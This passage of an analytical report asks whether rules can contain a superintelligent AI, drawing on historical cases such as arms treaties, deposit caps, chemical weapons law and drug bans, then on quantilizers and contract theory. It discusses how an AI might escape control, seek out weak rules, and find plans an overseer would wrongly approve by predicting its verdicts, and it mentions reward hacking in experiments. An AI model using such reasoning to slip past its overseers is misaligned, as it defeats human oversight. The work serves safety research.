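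The 1930 treaty named submarines and said exactly what they must do. Its drafters knew how submarines worked, but chose a rule that submarines could hardly follow. Governments broke it because a submarine that obeyed was likely to be sunk. Scharre and Lamberth think a complete ban might have worked better, since a rule that allows a weapon in some circumstances tends to break down during a war. They also suggest that countries could have agreed to use submarines only against warships.

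### Missile limits and multiple warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons. Its Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines for five years. Each side could check the other's launchers with satellites, which made the rule easy to enforce, but satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile.

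That mattered because a device called a MIRV lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A country that replaces the single warhead on every missile with three triples its warheads without building a launcher. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) quotes a June 1972 White House letter claiming that the 1,710 American missiles allowed under SALT I added up to about 5,900 warheads, or roughly 3.5 each.

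The negotiators knew about this gap, and it was part of the bargain. The United States had begun testing MIRVs in 1968, before the talks started. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, argued for banning them. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons out, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". But President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the history of the US defence department, notes that the agreement let the Soviet Union have more launchers because the Americans had more warheads and better technology.

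The arms control specialist Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that the proposed ban on MIRVs failed because the Nixon administration offered it on terms it knew the Soviet Union would refuse, including inspections on Soviet territory. Soviet negotiators had reason to want a ban, since their country had not yet tested a MIRV and the Americans had MIRVs ready to deploy.

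The American lead was brief. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the United States would keep more warheads throughout the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, which were larger than American ones and could eventually carry more warheads. In December 1974 Kissinger said, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully".

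Both countries got around the limit without breaking its wording. If the limit was meant to stop the arms race, it failed within two years. But Kissinger had also told the senators, approvingly, that the agreement confined the competition to technology. By that standard it worked as he intended, though he wrongly expected the United States to keep winning that competition.

### Deposit caps and money-market funds

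The fourth rule concerned savings, and people got around it without inventing any machine. In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress banned interest on checking accounts and told the Federal Reserve, the central bank, to cap the interest banks paid on savings. Many legislators believed that banks had offered high interest to compete for deposits, then made risky loans to pay for it.

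For about 30 years the caps made little difference, because banks seldom wanted to pay more than the caps allowed. Then inflation pushed up other interest rates. In 1981 a bank could pay at most 5.25 percent on an ordinary savings account, while Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, paid about 14 percent.

Most savers couldn't buy the bills. In 1970 the Treasury had raised the minimum purchase from $1,000 to $10,000, partly to discourage people from taking their savings out of banks. A year later two New York financiers, Bruce Bent and Henry Brown, set up the first money-market fund. It worked in three steps:

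1. Savers bought shares in the fund, often for $1 each.
2. The fund pooled their money and bought Treasury bills and other short-term loans that were too large for any of them to buy alone.
3. It passed the interest on to them after taking a fee.

The savers owned shares in a fund, not deposits in a bank, so the caps did not apply. Many funds also let customers write cheques. Among other loans, the funds bought large certificates of deposit, which banks issue and which the Federal Reserve had exempted from the caps in the early 1970s. Banks therefore ended up paying market rates for small savers' money through the funds, which was the kind of competition the caps were supposed to prevent.

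Money-market funds held less than $4 billion at the end of 1977 and more than $180 billion four years later. The Federal Reserve tried to slow their growth in March 1980 by making them set aside 15 percent of new money, but dropped the requirement that summer. Congress voted the same year to phase out the caps on the interest that savings accounts could pay, and in 1982 it let banks offer a competing account with no cap.

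The ban on interest for checking accounts led to a close substitute. In 1970 a savings bank in Worcester, Massachusetts, proposed an interest-paying savings account from which customers could withdraw money by writing a "negotiable order of withdrawal". The order looked and worked like a check. The state's highest court allowed the account in 1972, and other banks copied the idea.

The money-market fund is the best example of an unforeseen option among the four cases. Congress knew about Treasury bills and mutual funds in 1933, but it wrote nothing to cover a fund that combined them into a substitute for a bank account. In this report's terms, the fund was a strategy, and nobody in the United States tried it for 38 years. Nobody had much reason to try it sooner, because the caps cost savers very little for most of that time.

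### What legal scholars say about the lag

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, used the term "pacing problem" in a 2011 book for the growing gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. He attributes the gap to legislators, who tend to write laws as if the technology of their day would stay the same, and to the institutions that could update those laws, such as legislatures, regulators and courts, which have been getting slower. The deposit caps fit this pattern well, because Congress acted nine years after the first fund opened and then gave itself six more years to remove them.

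*Autonomy Has Outpaced International Space Law* (Ormsbee, 2025) describes a newer example. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to consult each other before doing anything in space that might harmfully interfere with others. Its drafters assumed there would be time to talk. In the first half of 2024, SpaceX satellites steered themselves away from possible collisions tens of thousands of times, and some of those decisions took a fraction of a second. Nobody set out to evade the treaty, but its safeguard depends on people having time to respond, which is also the issue in premise 4.

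David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Submarines illustrate both halves of the dilemma. In 1899 a ban would have required little sacrifice, but most delegates saw no great need for one. By 1922 everyone had seen the need, but too many navies wanted to keep their submarines.

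The dilemma explains the missile case less well. Gerard Smith predicted the harm before the Soviet Union had tested a MIRV, and Kissinger described the danger in a memo to Nixon in July 1970. They had the knowledge that Collingridge thought was usually missing at that stage, but the government still chose a temporary advantage.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argues that "the law can't keep up" lumps together several different problems. In a 2007 article, *Recurring Dilemmas*, she separates four:

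- A new activity may need a rule of its own. MIRVs did, if the two countries wanted to limit warheads.
- It may be unclear how an old rule applies. Lawyers could have argued over whether an experimental rocket counted as "war material".
- An old rule may now cover too much or too little. The deposit caps covered too little once savers could use funds.
- A rule may become obsolete, because the activity it governs has disappeared or the reason for it no longer holds. By 1980 the caps mainly prevented banks from keeping their customers.

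Her list is useful because the problems on it have different remedies. A court can settle an unclear rule without new law, but it usually can't supply a missing one. Many new technologies cause none of these problems. For example, murder laws that long predate drones still apply to a murder committed with one.

Treaties are especially hard to update because countries can rarely change one without each other's consent. In *Jurisprudential space junk*, the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares treaties that technology has made obsolete to dead satellites, which stay in orbit after they stop working. The submarine rule of 1930 may be an example. According to lagen.nu's *Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments* (1930), the countries agreed that the rule should remain in force without any time limit, so it outlived the rest of the treaty. The Lieber Institute notes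 that countries have not agreed a treaty specifically on submarine warfare since.

Rules like this can do harm by giving false reassurance. Someone who counts the rules on submarine warfare will think the subject is covered, although every major navy ignored the main rule in the Second World War. Similarly, an AI company might list ten safeguards on a system when its engineers know that several of them would not stop a capable system.

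### How far the cases support the argument about AI

Answers to the same questions for each case show how little the four have in common.

| New weapon or product | Did the drafters know of it? | Time from rule to effect | How the rule failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets (treaty of 1919) | They knew of simple rockets only | 25 years | Germany openly broke the treaty nine years before using the V-2 |
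| Submarines (rules of 1907, restated in 1930) | Yes | 8 years, then a few weeks of war | Both sides broke it |
| Multiple warheads (agreement of 1972) | Yes, from American tests | 2 years | Both sides outran it |
| Money-market funds (caps of 1933) | They knew the parts but not the combination | About 45 years | Savers and funds outran it |

Only the last case clearly supports premises 1 and 2 together. In that case, the drafters had not considered an option, their rule did not block it, and people used it to bring about what the rule was supposed to prevent. In the rocket case, the drafters were also ignorant, but Germany did not depend on their ignorance. In the other two cases, the negotiators could have described the problem in advance, and some did.

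#### Cases chosen because the rule failed

A writer who wants to show that new technology defeats old rules will look for rules that failed. Suppose governments have written 1,000 rules about weapons and finance. If 5 percent failed, the writer has 50 failures to choose from, and if 60 percent failed, the writer has 600. The writer can easily find four good examples in either case, so the examples are almost no evidence of how often rules fail.

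A better method is to pick a group of rules before looking at the results. One very small group is the Hague conference's 1899 bans on three new kinds of weapon: poison-gas shells, explosives dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Scharre and Lamberth find that only the ban on expanding bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. Two of the three bans failed, but three cases are far too few to rely on. Someone who began with no idea of the failure rate could conclude only that it probably lies between about 25 and 90 percent.

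Scharre and Lamberth's wider survey covers successes as well as failures. They conclude that many successful bans concern weapons that are not especially effective, so the successes are also a biased sample. Countries are most reluctant to give up a weapon that offers a decisive advantage. If getting past a constraint would greatly help a superintelligence, the constraint would have to hold in much the same situation.

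Selection bias is a serious problem for the strong conclusion that constraints will fail. It matters much less for the weak conclusion that careful people can be wrong about what their rule covers, because one good example, such as the money-market fund, is enough to show that.

Studying only failed rules gives a misleading picture of rules in general, but a system trying to escape would make a similar selection, looking for the weak rules and ignoring the strong ones. This helps the system a great deal if each rule blocks a different escape route, but much less if it has to get past all of them, because then the strongest rule matters most.

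#### Gaps that people left open on purpose

The submarine rules and SALT I are imperfect analogies because their drafters knew about the gaps that made them fail, so neither is evidence about the limits of human imagination. Both show that governments sometimes want an advantage more than a rule without gaps.

These cases support Karnofsky's version of the argument, in which people see the danger and still fail to block it. AI developers compete with each other, as the superpowers did, and one might leave a known weakness in its safeguards because fixing it would be slow or make its product less useful. A superintelligence would then have an easier task, since it would not need to find anything new.

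The two governments that wrote the SALT I limit in 1972 were also bound by it, and each could refuse any terms it disliked. Constraints on an AI system differ because they don't require the system's agreement, so a developer can close a gap on its own, at least while it still controls the system. Rules between competing developers or countries are more like SALT I and could fail in the same way.

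#### Opponents of equal intelligence

All the people who got past these rules were about as intelligent as the people who wrote them, which strengthens the analogy to a superintelligent AI. Two financiers, for example, founded the first money-market fund. If they could find such a large gap in the rules, a system that searches much better than any person could find it too.

But the equality also made the gaps easier for the other side to deal with. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs about six years after the first American tests. Bank regulators understood money-market funds once they had seen one. A strongly uncontainable system might use a method that people could neither copy nor understand, which did not happen in any of the four cases. Because none of them involved a superior opponent, we cannot use them to estimate how much worse one would be.

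Most of these opponents had abundant resources or sovereign power rather than abundant intelligence. Germany spent 300 million marks on the army's part of Peenemünde and staffed it with thousands of engineers and workers. The navies that broke the submarine rules belonged to sovereign states, and no higher authority could stop them. A constrained AI system would start with none of these advantages unless people gave it money, staff or control of equipment. It would have to acquire them while its overseers were watching, an obstacle Dornberger's team did not face after 1935.

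Human opponents were also easier to deter. Scharre and Lamberth argue that countries at war hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and far less because of legal penalties. A superintelligence might have no cities to lose and no reason to expect such retaliation. If so, even the rules that countries followed may be a poor guide to whether an AI would follow rules.

#### Rules that nobody has yet tried to get past

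A rule can last a long time because there is little to gain by breaking it. The deposit caps stood for decades while the reward for getting around them was small, and an observer in 1960 could have cited them as a success. They failed within a few years once market rates rose several percentage points above them. The submarine rules likewise caused no trouble in peacetime, when no navy had a reason to sink a merchant ship.

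The age of a constraint is weak evidence of its strength unless someone has had both the motive and the means to defeat it. This also applies to constraints on today's AI systems, as S.K. argued about the fact that these systems have not attempted a takeover. Developers can learn more by deliberately testing a constraint and rewarding skilled people or other AI systems for getting past it, although no such test can include an opponent more capable than any that exists.

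## Rules written to cover means nobody has invented yet

In 1933 Congress capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits. The cap applied only to banks, so savers later got around it by using money-market funds. If Congress had instead capped the interest anyone could pay on money that small savers could withdraw on demand, the law would have covered these funds, even though two financiers didn't set up the first one until 1971.

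A purpose-based rule forbids an aim or effect, whatever the means. If such rules work, premise 2 is false for them, because they block options their designers never considered. They would also ease the pacing problem, because legislators would not have to rewrite them for each new technology. The law on poison gas is a good test because diplomats started with a rule about one way of delivering gas and ended, almost a century later, with a rule about purposes.

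### Poison gas from 1899 to 1925

The Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed in 1899, banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread suffocating or harmful gases. The delegates were trying to stop a weapon that armies did not yet use. But their wording did not cover gas released without a projectile, and it arguably did not cover a gas shell that also had another purpose, such as scattering shrapnel.

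According to Thomas Faith in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, French soldiers fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas in August 1914, and German gunners fired shells containing irritants that October and the following January, all with little effect. On 22 April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers under the chemist Fritz Haber used no projectiles. They opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches, devastating the unprepared defenders.

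On 18 May Denman, a member of the British parliament, asked whether any convention forbade poison gas that did not come from a projectile. According to Hansard (1915), the official record of debates, Tennant replied for the government that the declaration's terms covered only projectiles. But he added that the "object of the prohibition" was obviously to stop armies from spreading gas, however they did it. Tennant was probably right about what the delegates had wanted, but they had written something narrower. Britain itself used Haber's method at Loos that September.

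The gap in the wording mattered less than this exchange suggests. Later in the war, armies delivered most of their gas in artillery and mortar rounds, which the declaration was meant to stop. Faith's estimates for four countries add up to 496,000 soldiers killed or wounded by gas. A better-worded declaration would have covered the cylinders at Ypres, but governments willing to fire gas shells would probably have ignored it.

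After the war, diplomats disagreed about whether a general ban was possible. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes a 1921–22 conference in Washington at which a committee of experts said it was not. They reported that nobody could prohibit research that might discover new gases, and that factories already made several of the known ones for peaceful uses. They thought the only practical limit was a ban on gassing cities and other large groups of civilians.

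The former US Secretary of State Elihu Root answered them the same day with a resolution using language from the Treaty of Versailles. It condemned every kind of gas warfare and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Washington treaty containing these words failed, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated them almost exactly.

The new wording did not mention projectiles, and it covered gases that no chemist had yet made. The experts were right that nobody could list future gases, but Root's ban did not need a list. Its weakness was that it applied only to use, so countries could still make and store chemical weapons. Most of them also read the protocol as a promise not to use gas first. Most of the main powers did not use gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, but Scharre and Lamberth's work on arms control suggests that fear of retaliation restrained them more than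 respect for the law did.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Over the next few years, experts at the League of Nations developed a principle now called the general-purpose criterion. It is central to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Under the criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose the treaty allows, such as medicine or industry, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

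The negotiators therefore had to decide only which reasons for having a toxic chemical were acceptable, not predict what chemists would invent. Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, concludes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (2023) that the treaty bans all chemical weapons, including those unknown when countries negotiated it.

#### Novichok nerve agents

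The treaty also lists particular chemicals. Until 2020 the lists did not include the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. A woman died that summer after coming across a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same poison. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that the attack was illegal even though the agent was on no list, because the criterion covers any chemical used to poison people. In November 2019 the members agreed to list two families of Novichoks and one further agent, and the change took effect in June 2020.

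Western governments knew of the Novichoks by the 1990s but deliberately kept them off the lists to avoid exposing their sources or publicising a new class of poison. The case is therefore better evidence that a rule can cover what it does not name than that it can cover what nobody has imagined. But the criterion did not depend on what those governments knew, so it would have applied equally to a poison nobody had foreseen.

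In August 2020, weeks after the new lists took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. That agent was not on the lists either, although it combined features of two of the new entries. Alexander Kelle, a former official of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete" (Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). He reports an estimate that the two newly listed families already contained about 300 billion possible molecules.

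The Navalny poison resembles a nearest unblocked strategy, though there is no public proof that the poisoners chose it because it was unlisted. If they did, the choice gave them no legal advantage, because the prohibition covered the new agent as fully as the old ones.

#### Why inspectors still need lists

The lists remain because an official can in principle check a molecule against a list, but has no such way to tell what its owner plans to do with it. Members have to declare their work with listed chemicals, and some declarations lead to an OPCW inspection. Kelle notes that even checking a molecule against a list is hard for officials who are not chemists, since many entries describe families of molecules rather than single ones.

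Costanzi writes that some of the chemical families are so broad that inspectors spend time at textile factories whose flame retardants have no apparent use in making nerve agents. He would narrow those entries and widen others, including some that name only one chemical.

The treaty's ban therefore covers new poisons automatically, but its system of checks mostly does not. Hotchkiss and Clapham list the discovery of new toxic compounds among the risks that AI creates for the OPCW's work in *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges*. The ban would apply to any such compound as soon as an AI system found it, but a factory could make it without declaring it as a listed chemical, and inspectors might not know to look for it.

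#### What the ban did in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in October 2013, after rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed at least 1,200 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Costanzi cites figures from the Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, which attributes nearly all the chemical attacks in the war to the Syrian government. In the ten months or so before Syria joined, 38 attacks killed 1,444 people. From then until 2019, 311 attacks killed 517.

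Costanzi counts this as a success, because the average attack killed 38 people before Syria joined and fewer than two afterwards. The Ghouta attack accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the earlier attacks killed fewer than seven people each on average, still about four times the later figure. Changes in the war may explain some of the remaining drop, but a likely cause is that Syria gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients, which an international operation then destroyed.

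Most of the later attacks used chlorine. The treaty forbids using chlorine as a weapon, but Syria could keep buying it because it has many legitimate uses, such as making water safe to drink.

Syria broke the treaty, as navies broke the submarine rules, rather than exploiting a gap in it. A purpose-based rule can close gaps in its wording, but it does not stop someone who is willing to break it. Destroying the stockpile probably saved the most lives in Syria, because it limited the resources available. Constraining an AI system whose aims conflict with a rule would likewise require some barrier or check in addition to the rule itself.

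### Designer drugs

Drug laws offer hundreds of cases, far more than the history of poison gas. When a government bans a drug by name, chemists can often change the molecule slightly and produce a drug that has a similar effect but isn't named in the law. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA) was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive (mind-altering) substances at the end of 2025, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). Fifty of them had first appeared in Europe that year, about one a week. The agency says producers are pursuing a "reactive replacement strategy".

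This is the nearest unblocked strategy on an industrial scale, and it requires only ordinary chemists and steady demand. Governments have responded by banning whole families of related molecules.

#### What happened after family bans

Nitazenes are a family of synthetic opioids, some far stronger than heroin. They have largely replaced fentanyl-type drugs in Europe since 2019. China, whose controls affect the supply to Europe, first restricted ten nitazenes by name. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe's preparedness* warned that producers might respond with new nitazenes or move to another family. In July 2025 China banned the whole nitazene family, and the agency's 2026 report cites preliminary evidence that this may substantially reduce the supply in Europe.

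But another family of opioids, the orphines, may take their place. In its news release on the report, EUDA (2026) counts nine new orphines since 2024 and 18 deaths linked to them between June 2024 and January 2026. China's family-wide ban cannot have caused the orphines' arrival, because they reached Europe the year before it. But the ban may help them spread by removing a competitor.

Germany has had a similar experience over a longer period. Its 2016 law on new psychoactive substances prohibits groups of related chemicals. According to *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* (Kühnl, Aydin and colleagues, 2022), the law was meant to stop producers from designing new drugs in response to each ban. In July 2025 the German health ministry (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit) proposed revising all seven groups and adding two more. Its *Ordinance amending Annexes to the Narcotics Act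 and the New Psychoactive Substances* explains that some of the newest variants fall outside the existing groups.

Britain passed a broader law in the same year as Germany. It bans the supply of almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, so a molecule can't escape the ban just by being new. Alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines are exempt.

| What the rule names | Example | What stays open |
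|---|---|---|
| Particular substances | China's first nitazene controls | Slightly different molecules |
| Families of substances | China's 2025 ban; Germany's groups | Other families |
| An effect or purpose | Britain's 2016 law; the Chemical Weapons Convention | No new substance, but someone has to judge the effect or purpose |

The broader laws did less to change what people took. *Legal approaches to new psychoactive substances* (van Amsterdam, Burgess and van den Brink, 2023) reviewed evaluations of the British and German laws and found that broad bans may make enforcement easier but are not very effective at reducing use, and may even worsen the health problems. It concluded that the disadvantages outweighed the benefits. A review like this cannot show how many people would have taken these drugs without the laws, so the laws may have reduced use somewhat. But if Britain's aim was to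 stop people from taking dangerous new drugs, closing the gap in the law's wording did not achieve it.

### Permitted lists

A permitted list allows only named actions and refuses everything else. If designers leave a useful action off it, that action stays blocked, and whoever wanted it will probably complain. Leaving a harmful action off a list of forbidden actions is more dangerous, because the action may remain available and the designers may discover the omission only after the harm.

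In the earlier example, a company's purchasing program chose suppliers that polluted a river instead of paying $95 to the cheapest clean one. If the program is allowed to buy only from suppliers the company has inspected, it will pay $95, and the river stays clean even if there are 500 dirty suppliers nobody has heard of. But the rule costs the company money when a new, clean supplier offers the part for $79, because the company pays $16 too much for every part until someone inspects that supplier.

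That matters little to a company buying parts. It matters much more to people who want an AI system to discover medicines or prove theorems, because they are asking for things nobody has thought of. A list of approved medicines would keep the system from proposing a new one. Designers can avoid this by approving broad kinds of action, such as "run simulations" and "write reports", but broader entries also let in more unforeseen options. A report can contain the design of Bostrom's attractive device with its hidden side effect, or an argument that persuades its reader to do something foolish.

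Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful plan. If a list permits 20 actions, there are 20¹⁰ possible ten-step plans, or about 10 trillion. Designers can't study them all, even if they have studied each action thoroughly. The money-market fund was a plan of this kind, since every step in it was already legal.

A list of permitted actions is still a great improvement if every harmful plan needs at least one action that is not on it. A system that can only move pieces on a chessboard cannot empty a bank account, however cleverly it combines its moves. If the list includes talking to people, designers would find it much harder to show that every harmful plan needs an unlisted action.

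### Contracts that cannot name every event

Employers have always had to give instructions to people who will meet situations nobody mentioned. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party should do and will receive in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with reward functions, the rules used to score how good each outcome is when training a learning system.

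Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and reward functions are nearly always incomplete, for similar reasons. The people who write them do not think of everything, and thinking longer costs money. Some of what they care about is hard to measure or describe. They may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

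#### The mover and the vase

In one of their examples, a robot earns points for carrying boxes across a room. Engineers train it in an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks the vase over because its reward function does not account for vases. A human mover whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase.

The contract doesn't mention the vase in either case, but the mover knows that it comes with unwritten terms. If she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Courts and customs fill the gaps, and she can roughly predict how. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suspect that any robust way of aligning AI with human wishes will need something similar. They want a system that can consult a community's values when it meets something new, rather than one with those values written in by engineers, which they think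 is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

This looks more practical now than it did in 2018, because language models have learned a lot about human customs from text. A current model would almost certainly know not to break the vase. But the mover is careful both because she understands the custom and because she would suffer if she ignored it. A superintelligence could understand human customs perfectly and have no job or reputation to lose.

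Customs also take time to form. People agree about vases because they have owned breakable things for thousands of years. An unforeseen option may well involve a technology they have never heard of, so they would have no settled view about it.

#### When unforeseen events do not matter

The economists Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, showed that under certain conditions it makes no difference whether the parties to a contract can describe future events, as long as they can forecast how much they might gain or lose and how likely each result is.

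Suppose a bakery orders a machine for next year, before it or the manufacturer knows what the best design will be. Both expect the best design to be worth about $50,000 to the bakery and cost about $30,000 to build. They can sign a contract now for whichever design turns out to create the most value, at a price of $40,000, and fill in the physical details next year, when they know what is possible. Each may be tempted to lie about which design is best, but the contract can include a procedure that makes honesty the better choice for both.

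This is a purpose-based rule in mathematical form. If it carried over to AI, people who could not imagine what a superintelligence might do could still specify how much they would mind each result. But the result depends on several conditions:

- The parties can attach probabilities to their possible gains and losses.
- Both of them learn what has happened once it happens.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate, or else they dislike risk at least a little.
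- Two situations that differ only in ways neither party cares about lead to the same gains and losses.

Maskin and Tirole did not claim that real contracts meet these conditions. They were criticizing economists who assumed that people could calculate future gains perfectly yet could not write good contracts. Oliver Hart and John Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts do remain incomplete.

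The condition least likely to hold for a superintelligence is that both parties learn what has happened. The bakery can see whether the machine bakes bread, but people who had an agreement with a strongly uncontainable system might not understand what it had done, and so could not check its account. A contract also needs a court or some other power that can enforce it against either side. If the system became stronger than the people who made the agreement, it would set the terms of any renegotiation.

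### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

Work on contracts also suggests rewarding people less strongly for the part of a job that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the example of teachers. A school that pays them according to test scores may get good scores but little creative thinking, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, an AI system could be made to pursue its measured goal less hard.

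Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, gave this idea a precise form that she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work. A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

1. It starts from a set of ordinary actions, each with a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. It ranks them by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
3. It keeps the best fraction *q*, measured by probability. If *q* is 0.05, it keeps the top 5 percent.
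4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the system imitates ordinary behaviour. As *q* approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that an ordinary person might conceivably take.

#### The bound on harm

Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that ordinary behaviour produces action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to 1, it divides each of them by *q*. It gives every other action a probability of zero. So for every action,

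*Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from ordinary behaviour / *q*.

Suppose one ordinary action in 1,000 causes a disaster. With *q* = 0.05, the quantilizer's risk is at most 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02, or one in 50. It reaches that level only if all the disastrous actions are in the top 5 percent. If a system always took the highest-scoring action and that action was disastrous, its risk would be 100 percent.

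| Fraction kept (*q*) | Highest possible risk if the ordinary risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 100% (no protection) |

The derivation does not require knowing which actions are harmful, so the bound covers dangers that nobody foresaw, provided they are rare in ordinary behaviour. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of such systems, compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Someone who does this will very probably get a good apple, even if they cannot recognise a rotten one.

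#### When the bound fails

The bound applies to a single choice, and the risk grows quickly when a system makes many. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent with an ordinary risk of 0.001 per choice, and about 87 percent with a risk of 0.02.

The risk is greater for plans with several steps. Suppose a disaster requires five unusual steps in a row, and an ordinary person has a 1 percent chance of taking each, so the ordinary risk is one in 10 billion. A quantilizer that applies *q* = 0.05 separately at each step could have a 20 percent chance of taking each, which raises the risk to about one in 3,000. Engineers can avoid this by applying the method once to the whole plan, but that works only if ordinary people are reasonably likely to come up with good whole plans.

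The ordinary actions also have to be safe when a machine takes them. A trader who sells some shares does no harm, but a system that places the same order a million times might crash the market. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where engineers would get a set of actions they could trust. If they train a model to imitate people, it may sometimes do things no person would do, and records of human behavior cannot show how dangerous those things are.

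Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the bound holds only if people count harm without subtracting benefits. Ordinary behaviour can look safe on average because some actions do great good that the system's score does not measure, offsetting the great harm done by others. The quantilizer might then discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. If the unmeasured benefits have no upper limit, quantilizing guarantees nothing about overall performance.

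Carey also tried the method on three simple computer tasks in which the score given to the system differed from what the designer wanted. In the pinball task, for example, a system could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Systems trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those systems. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the task of making a simulated robot hop, and only when *q* was 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The experiments therefore support the claim that quantilizing is safer than maximising, but they give much less reason to prefer it to copying people.

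#### What it costs in usefulness

Setting *q* to 0.05 is roughly like asking 20 ordinary people for suggestions and taking the best. That could be good enough for choosing a supplier, but it would not have produced the proof of VP ≠ VNP. If an ordinary attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of proving a theorem, *q* has to be about a billionth before the system is likely to succeed. At that setting, the bound is useful only if the ordinary risk of disaster is far below one in a billion.

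*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long paper from Google DeepMind, rejects weaker optimisation for this sort of reason. Weaker optimisation would limit all of the system's planning, and the paper does not expect the added safety to justify the lost performance. It sees more promise in training that ignores results beyond a short period, so that the system has no incentive to develop elaborate long-term plans. It cites an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which this method, combined with feedback from an overseer, prevented a language model from learning to cheat over several steps.

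### Who decides what counts as harm

Broad rules are easier to write than long lists but harder to apply. Everyone agrees that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids poisoning a politician, yet its members have never settled the case of Alexei Navalny's poisoning. According to Kelle, Russia asked the OPCW for a technical visit and the organisation had a team ready, but the visit never took place. When 45 countries sent Russia formal questions in October 2021, it replied with documents that did not answer them and accused four European governments of misusing the treaty.

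Members can also dispute what an allowed purpose covers. The convention allows some toxic chemicals to be used for law enforcement, but its broad wording left open for decades whether this included spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as opioids. Members had to decide the question in 2021, and they decided that it did not.

An AI developer could give its system the purpose-based rule "do nothing that would seriously harm people", which covers every method, known or unknown. But if an overseer has to approve each plan, the protection is only as good as the overseer's judgement. Suppose the overseer wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. A system that can predict the overseer's verdicts and searches through 10,000 harmful plans is almost certain to find one that will pass, an unblocked strategy that exploits an error in the overseer's judgement rather than a gap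 in the rule. The danger is much smaller if the system cannot predict the verdicts, because it would have to submit about 1,000 harmful plans for each success, and the overseer should notice long before that.

Courts and treaties mostly judge acts after the event, which is easier than judging plans in advance. A court can wait to see who died before deciding who was responsible, because it will still exist afterwards. If premise 4 is true, people may have no chance to respond once a superintelligence has acted, so somebody would have to judge its plans in advance. A strongly uncontainable system would make this as hard as possible.

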